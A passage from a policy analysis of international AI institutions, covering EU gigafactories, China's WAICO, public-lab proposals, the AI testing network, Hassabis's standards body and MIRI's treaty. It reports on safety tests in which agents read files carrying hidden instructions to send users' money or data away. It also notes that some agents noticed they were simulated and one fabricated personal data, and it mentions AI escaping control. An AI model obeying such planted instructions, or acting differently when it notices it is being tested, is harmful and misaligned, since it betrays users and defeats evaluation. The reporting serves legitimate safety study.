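| AI Factories and related EuroHPC upgrades | €800 million over three years, announced in 2024 | Computing for start-ups and researchers | No |
| RAISE | €107 million for the pilot | Support for science | No |
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund | Up to five very large data centres | Only if a developer uses them to do so |
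| Frontier AI Initiative | Mainly computing time | Help for existing developers | That is the aim, but no new public lab would do it |
| Centre for Future Generations' plan (not adopted) | €30–35 billion over three years | A new public lab | Yes |

Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips. The lab proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would have 400,000, counting each superchip as two. If Europe builds all five gigafactories, it will have roughly the hardware the think tank asked for, but no institution with priority in using it. Petropoulos and colleagues made a similar complaint about the smaller AI Factories, which they said lacked both the concentrated resources and the research strategy needed for frontier work.

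Even the full lab would have been small beside the largest companies. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it expected to spend $175–185 billion on capital projects that year. The Centre for Future Generations' budget for the lab averages €10.5 billion a year, or roughly $12 billion, so Alphabet's planned spending is about 15 times as high. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Alphabet's data centres also run search, YouTube and services for cloud customers, but small gains in efficiency would not let a research lab close a gap that large.

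### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has founded an international AI organisation that offers shared development without a shared lab. China's premier proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Neither the United States nor any EU country is on the list.

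Cao and Sun (2026) reported 38 founding members in November in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress had ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so two more were needed. He worries that a body with so few full members would hardly count as an international organisation.

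WAICO offers training, joint research, and a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers. It would also encourage open-source projects and try to align members' technical standards. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries. Magliveras notes that the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and that its funding comes from members' annual contributions, plus donations from companies and individuals if its council approves. He does not list running a laboratory or training a frontier model among its functions.

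This could be more useful to a member such as Zambia than a small share in a laboratory abroad, because it addresses the lack of skills and infrastructure that Ho and colleagues thought would stop poor countries from benefiting. But most members have limited technology of their own, and SESEC leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. A country that joined to avoid relying on American companies could come to depend on Chinese ones instead.

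WAICO is unlikely to directly affect the race to build frontier AI much, because China's companies keep their own labs and the agreement doesn't call for anyone to stop building. It could affect proliferation more if the open-source projects it supports include powerful models.

### Would a public lab intensify the race?

Juijn and colleagues wanted the lab they proposed to be competitive by 2026. The year is nearly over and the lab doesn't exist. If a government started building one today, frontier AI would have advanced further by the time the buildings had power.

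Petropoulos and colleagues answered this objection in January 2025 by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources that had just released a strong model. Progress now depended less on imitating human writing and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. They argued that this gave newcomers a chance and that the developer with "the deepest pockets" wouldn't automatically win. DeepSeek does show that a smaller lab can close much of the gap. But repeating an advance is usually cheaper than making it first, and OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning and had far more money.

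The better a public lab was at building frontier AI, the more it would add to the pressure on everyone to move fast. OpenAI would have no reason to hurry because of a lab two years behind it. If the lab drew level, the companies would have one more rival to worry about, and the governments that had paid for it would be reluctant to let it fall back. Critics sometimes complain both that a public lab would be hopelessly behind and that it would fuel the race, but it is unlikely to do much of both at once.

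Even a lab that trails the leading companies could speed them up by publishing methods they could use, and they would publish much less in return. Its demand for chips might slow them in the short run, but probably not by much. Juijn and colleagues note that Google alone had ordered 400,000 GB200s, twice as many as the lab they propose would need.

The research programmes are a better reason to accept these costs than the hope of catching up. If one of them produced a design that was both safer and at least as capable, companies would copy it out of self-interest. A safer design that cost more to run would be harder to spread, because companies that adopted it would be at a disadvantage. Europe has an advantage over a lab acting alone because the EU can set rules for AI sold in its market, and a safer design is easier to require once a public lab has shown that it works.

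A lab funded on that argument would need enough computing power for serious experiments, but it wouldn't need to build the world's best chatbot. The government should judge the lab on whether its designs work and whether others adopt them, because judging it by its place on a leaderboard would give it good reason to copy the companies.

### What should the lab publish?

LAION wanted the public lab to give researchers access to its training data and to release its models, a step that can't be reversed. The usual reply to concerns about misuse is that capable models are already public. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, and companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs whatever European governments decide. If a public lab's best model were no more capable than one people can already download, publishing it would help a criminal very little.

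That reply works for a lab that trails the frontier, but a lab that reached the frontier and published at once would cut the delay from months to nothing. The defensive work that Ho and colleagues describe depends on that delay, because people repairing infrastructure need to use the stronger model before attackers have it.

Publishing the data and training methods would go further than releasing weights, since it would also help other developers build their next model. LAION has a good scientific reason for wanting the data open, because researchers can't properly establish what a model learned without seeing its training data. But the same data and methods could help a government or company that has plenty of chips and lacks the know-how.

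The Centre for Future Generations proposes openness where it is responsible and secrecy where it is necessary, so somebody would have to decide case by case. One workable rule would be to evaluate each model for dangerous abilities and withhold the weights until equally capable open models exist elsewhere. Until then, outside scientists could study the model on the lab's secure computers. This would give academics much of what they lack now, but small businesses would not get the full control over weights and data that LAION promised them, because they would still be using the newest models on somebody else's servers.

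## Can an international body make AI safer without building it?

A body that never trains a frontier model has no dangerous weights of its own to publish or lose. But it has to use models built by others, so its work depends on who provides them and on what terms. Proposals for such a body cover three different jobs. A research institute, the most like CERN of the three, would look for ways to make AI safer. A testing body would check what existing models can do. An inspectorate would enforce rules that companies and governments might want to break, and it is the only one of the three that could stop them.

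### A shared laboratory for safety research

In 2023, Ho and colleagues outlined an AI Safety Project that would pair researchers with engineers, give them plenty of compute, and get its models through agreements with the leading developers. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil-society groups to start it, because countries disagree about how risky AI is. They wanted broad membership later, so that developers everywhere would take the findings seriously. The project would publish its safety results and could license any commercially valuable inventions cheaply to its members.

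One worry Ho and colleagues raise is that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies. Somebody inside a company can see a training run going wrong and argue with the people in charge of it, while a researcher in Geneva hears about it later, if at all. Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold posts in both places. They also hope the project's prestige would attract people who don't yet work on safety, so that the companies would lose fewer of their own researchers.

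The other worry was that a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to help someone rebuild it. Companies would therefore resist giving access, and dangerous technology could spread if they agreed. Ho and colleagues would limit membership and divide up sensitive information, but limiting membership conflicts with the broad participation they want in the long run.

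The risk of giving researchers access to models depends on the kind of research. Ho and colleagues think people can design evaluations and do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) with query access, which lets them send prompts and read the replies. Mechanistic interpretability researchers need the weights because they study a model's internal workings, but they can often use older models. The research that needs the deepest access can therefore often use the models that companies have least reason to guard.

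They are probably too optimistic about query access. Chatham House thinks that designing good evaluations may require the ability to copy a model, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that query access is not enough for many rigorous audits. A tester who can only send prompts may learn that a model refuses to help make a pathogen, but the tester has to be able to retrain the model to find out what a thief could get from it after training away its refusals.

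The institution Chatham House proposes would have data centres and would seek access to companies' training data and design details as well as their models. It could then compare rival companies' systems, which no company can do because it lacks inside access to its rivals. CERN's council gives each member state one vote, and its treaty gives it legal immunities. Chatham House thinks a similar structure would help protect the institution from political pressure and corporate capture. But the institution would still depend for model weights on companies that know far more than it does, and Chatham House warns that they might come to dominate it. It also points out that some harms appear only once people use a system for a particular purpose, and that a laboratory is badly placed to find these.

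### Bengio's non-profit labs

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and one of Ho's co-authors, wants safety researchers to build some AI systems. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit labs, under multilateral oversight, to work on defences against AI that had escaped human control. He preferred several labs to one so that no single accident or takeover would be decisive.

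In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from philanthropists rather than governments. It is working on what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for another AI system. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, argues for the design and sets out a research plan, but does not demonstrate that the design works.

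Bengio's labs therefore fall between the two camps, since they would build AI as a safeguard rather than to compete with companies' products. That position may be hard to maintain. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it monitors, so protecting people from frontier AI would eventually require something close to frontier AI. LawZero's initial funding is less than a thousandth of what the Centre for Future Generations budgeted for a European frontier lab. It can test the idea at small scale by starting from open-weight models, but would need a government or company to fund it at full scale.

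### What governments have tested together

Governments have come closest to a shared safety institution with a network of their national institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The founders called the network "a forum" for technical experts and said that their work on testing "may include" joint exercises. They didn't claim it was the alternative to a joint lab, although others have since presented it that way.

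It has published three of these exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which covered cybersecurity and conversations in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay and Telugu. In July 2025 the members tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

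*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the agent exercise, in which Britain led a strand on cybersecurity and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made an innocent request, but the agent had to read a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with another contact. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people checked the judgements.

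The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one about 23%. In the earlier test of conversations, some pass rates had reached 99%, but Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the two exercises closely because the models and topics differed. The pass rate also reflects competence as well as safety. Agents could fail an ambiguous task because they couldn't use the tools, and they failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. So the larger model did not necessarily behave dangerously in all the tasks it failed.

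The judges were not very reliable either. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, usually by being too lenient. In a few cases agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One agent produced false personal data for a fake application while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues say the members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to produce scores. The exercise did teach them that, but a government would be unwise to ban or approve a model based on a similar test.

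The work of joint testing was also divided unevenly. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. There is no record of Canada running one either, so lack of money isn't the whole explanation. The automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one strand to lead.

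The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later joint test. In December 2025 the members dropped "Safety" from their name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that when the members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. They plan to work on agents next. Shared practices are useful because two institutes that test the same model differently can't compare their results. But the network has no power to make a company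 hand over a model or delay its release.

### Testing by permission

National testers have only a little more formal power, at least in the United States, the country that matters most. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and on its face it lets companies decline.

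In practice that could be unwise, because a government that can take a company's product off the market makes requests that are voluntary only in a narrow sense. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face something close to licensing.

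An international tester could make no such threat. It would need the consent of the companies and probably of the US government, and it could lose either after publishing an embarrassing result. Governments could address this by making access for the tester a condition of selling AI in their markets. Chatham House notes that aerospace companies already have to share information to meet safety requirements. The EU could impose an access rule without American agreement, though a company might respond by releasing its best models elsewhere first.

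### Rules before laboratories

Some campaigners for international limits on AI argued in 2026 that a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. In their view, politicians might fund a new lab that trails the companies, but it would do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of the leading developers would do a lot, but the companies won't agree to it. They also argued that more safety research wouldn't change anyone's incentives, because the political will to enforce limits is missing. They therefore want a treaty setting "red lines" that no developer may cross, followed by inspectors modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

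They say that this order, first the agreement and then the institution, follows precedents including the nuclear one, but in the nuclear case the institution came first. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, for signature in 1968. The treaty then gave the agency's inspectors much more to do, so the agreement and the institution developed together.

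The campaigners are right that research alone won't stop a company that wants to go ahead, but enforcement depends on research more than they acknowledge. A ban on models that can help someone build a biological weapon is hard to enforce unless inspectors can tell which models those are, and the joint tests suggest that governments are not yet good at measuring such capabilities. A compute cap is easier to check because inspectors can count chips.

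#### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis put forward a more modest plan than his old hope for a CERN for AGI. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and based on FINRA, which polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A model would count as frontier if it scored above set thresholds on a group of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

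He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough. That would provide some of the freedom to pause that MAGIC was supposed to create, without a joint laboratory. But it would apply only to companies that need the American market, so a Chinese developer selling at home could carry on.

Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and was encouraged by his talks with the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. But federal oversight was dropped from the plan after a draft White House order did not get enough support within the administration. The three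 companies now plan to go ahead by themselves, perhaps in early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026). Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

The comparison with FINRA is much weaker without government involvement. FINRA can force a broker out of the business because American law requires most brokers to join, but three AI companies have no such power over a fourth. If they agreed to delay their products, they might also face questions from antitrust authorities.

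#### MIRI's halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers draft a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as MAGIC's cap, and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

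A rough calculation supports the figure of 16. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years. Somebody with that many chips in a basement could therefore break the approval rule but not the ban, unless algorithms improved.

MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At that rate of improvement, a training run within the treaty's limit could match it after about 15 months. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by the same estimate. The treaty would therefore restrict research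 on better algorithms too, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

Enforcement of the treaty would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a rogue project. The treaty's proposers admit that the political will doesn't exist, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its lead. The treaty could also fail if training AI stopped requiring so much compute.

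MIRI's researchers list conditions that might end the halt, including years of demonstrated success in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". So even the strictest of these plans, which starts with inspectors, might eventually lead to something like a joint lab.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

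The usual objection to a safety-only body is that it would study outdated systems and, without access to the largest models, miss dangerous behaviour that may appear only in them. South Korea's institute found slight evidence for this during the agent exercise, when it ran the tasks on open-weight models of different sizes. Larger models generally passed more often, but in one family the larger version did worse than the smaller one on the fraud tasks. Seah and colleagues don't know why, and suspect that the automated judge may have mislabelled some answers. If the result is real, testing a small model can mislead people about a larger one in the same family.

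Still, the objection has weakened since Ho and colleagues wrote. Researchers can now study the internals of open-weight models only months behind the frontier without permission. That is enough for much of interpretability and for developing new tests, but deciding whether a company should release a particular model requires examining that model beforehand. None of the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to a model before release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision.

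Safety researchers can do most of their work with access to a frontier model that someone else built. The exception is testing new designs and training methods at scale, which is also the best argument for a public lab that builds frontier models. A safety-only body would have to persuade a company to run these experiments, and the company would be giving up valuable compute for a method that might make its product worse.

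The opposite complaint, that safety research makes AI more capable, is sometimes true. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, working partly on safety, showed that an AI system could be trained using people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. A later version of that method helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Evaluations can have a similar effect, because a developer can also use a good test of hacking ability as a training target.

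A safety body could withhold some of this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, Canada's institute recommends in a post for the network being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Secrecy works less well for techniques that make models more reliable, because the body would exist to get companies to use them, and companies would adopt them partly to improve their products. A safety-only body would probably speed up AI a little by sharing such techniques, though much less than a public lab that reached the frontier would.
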